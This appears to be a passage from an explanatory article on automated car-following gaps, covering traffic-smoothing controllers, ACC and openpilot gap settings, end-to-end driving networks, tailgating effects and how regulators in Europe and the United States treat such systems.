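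The pattern is consistent with a smoothing effect but does not prove one. Vehicles near the controlled cars also drove more slowly on average, and the team estimated fuel use per unit of time. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per kilometre. The controlled cars kept to assigned lanes, which may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the controller. Jang and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Their 9% energy saving comes from a simulation in which 4% of cars were controlled. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars in the field, but this estimate is also limited by not knowing how the traffic would have moved without them.

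Hand-designed controllers can also smooth traffic. In the earlier ring-road experiments, one car with a hand-written rule cut the variance in speed by 50 to 80% and fuel use by 20 to 40%. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller broke up a wave on the Wednesday of the Nashville test. Both controllers leave a longer gap when traffic ahead is uneven and use it to avoid braking. A person following at 1 s, or a policy that copies that person, lacks this extra gap.

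### How products set the gap

Ordinary ACC offers a few fixed gap settings. In the cars that Gunter and colleagues tested, the fitted time gaps at the shortest setting run from 0.5 to 1.1 s, excluding a separate standstill distance of 5 to 15 m. With that distance included, the total gap at 25 m/s is 1.0 to 1.3 s at the shortest setting and 2.0 to 2.5 s at the longest. Makridis and colleagues measured just over 1 s at the shortest setting and up to 3.5 s at the longest. The shortest settings are thus close to the gaps that drivers near Cologne commonly keep, although the makers designed them without imitating drivers.

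openpilot, whose code is public, offers driving styles instead of bars on a dashboard. In the code as it stood in 2024, the "aggressive", "standard" and "relaxed" styles used time gaps of 1.25, 1.45 and 1.75 s plus a fixed 6 m. At 25 m/s these come to 37, 42 and 50 m. A neural network estimates the position and speed of the car ahead, and a conventional optimiser then plans the acceleration. An optional experimental mode gives a network trained on human driving more say over speed, including stops at traffic lights. In the ordinary mode, the gap is a number that anyone can read and change.

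Other companies leave more to the network. Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving system described a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Wayve, a London company, also describes its driving software as one network that learns from data. Neither description gives a time gap. Such a network presumably keeps gaps similar to those in its training data, but the companies may select cautious drivers, correct the gaps or add a separate limit. Finding out which gaps the cars keep would require measuring them on the road at known speeds and settings.

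### How drivers respond to the car behind

The gap an automated car keeps can also change how the person in front drives. Liu and colleagues found that tailgated drivers on German motorways kept closer to the car ahead. They compared only stretches in which the speed of the car ahead followed a similar pattern, so different traffic ahead is less likely to explain the result. Drivers in dense traffic could still have had short gaps in front and behind for other reasons.

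A controller that copied the common highD gap would often count as a tailgater under the 1 s limit. If people respond to it as they do to a human tailgater, the driver ahead of it would also move closer to the next car, leaving the three cars less room to absorb a sudden stop. This is an inference, since the recordings contain human followers, but it is plausible because a driver looking in the mirror sees the distance and usually cannot tell what is controlling the car behind.

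### What regulators ask

When Ciuffo and colleagues wrote in 2021, no law set requirements that an ACC system had to meet before sale. Lawmakers treated ACC as a comfort feature that the driver was responsible for supervising. Vehicle regulations do not usually consider effects on traffic, but the researchers asked for rules that would guarantee string stability in ACC and any later automated systems. They warned that without such rules, more advanced cars could also be string unstable.

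UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to systems that assist with both speed and steering while the driver supervises. Countries that apply it approve a system before it is sold. The driver stays responsible, and the system must check that the driver is paying attention and give a warning if not. By contrast, under Regulation 157, discussed earlier, the system itself drives and must keep a minimum gap.

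The United States does not approve driver-assistance systems in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. In 2021 it also ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which such a system had been in use shortly beforehand. Crash reports can reveal a controller that brakes too late, but they are much less likely to reveal one that turns a slight slowdown into a queue, because the car that has to stop may be far behind the car using the controller.
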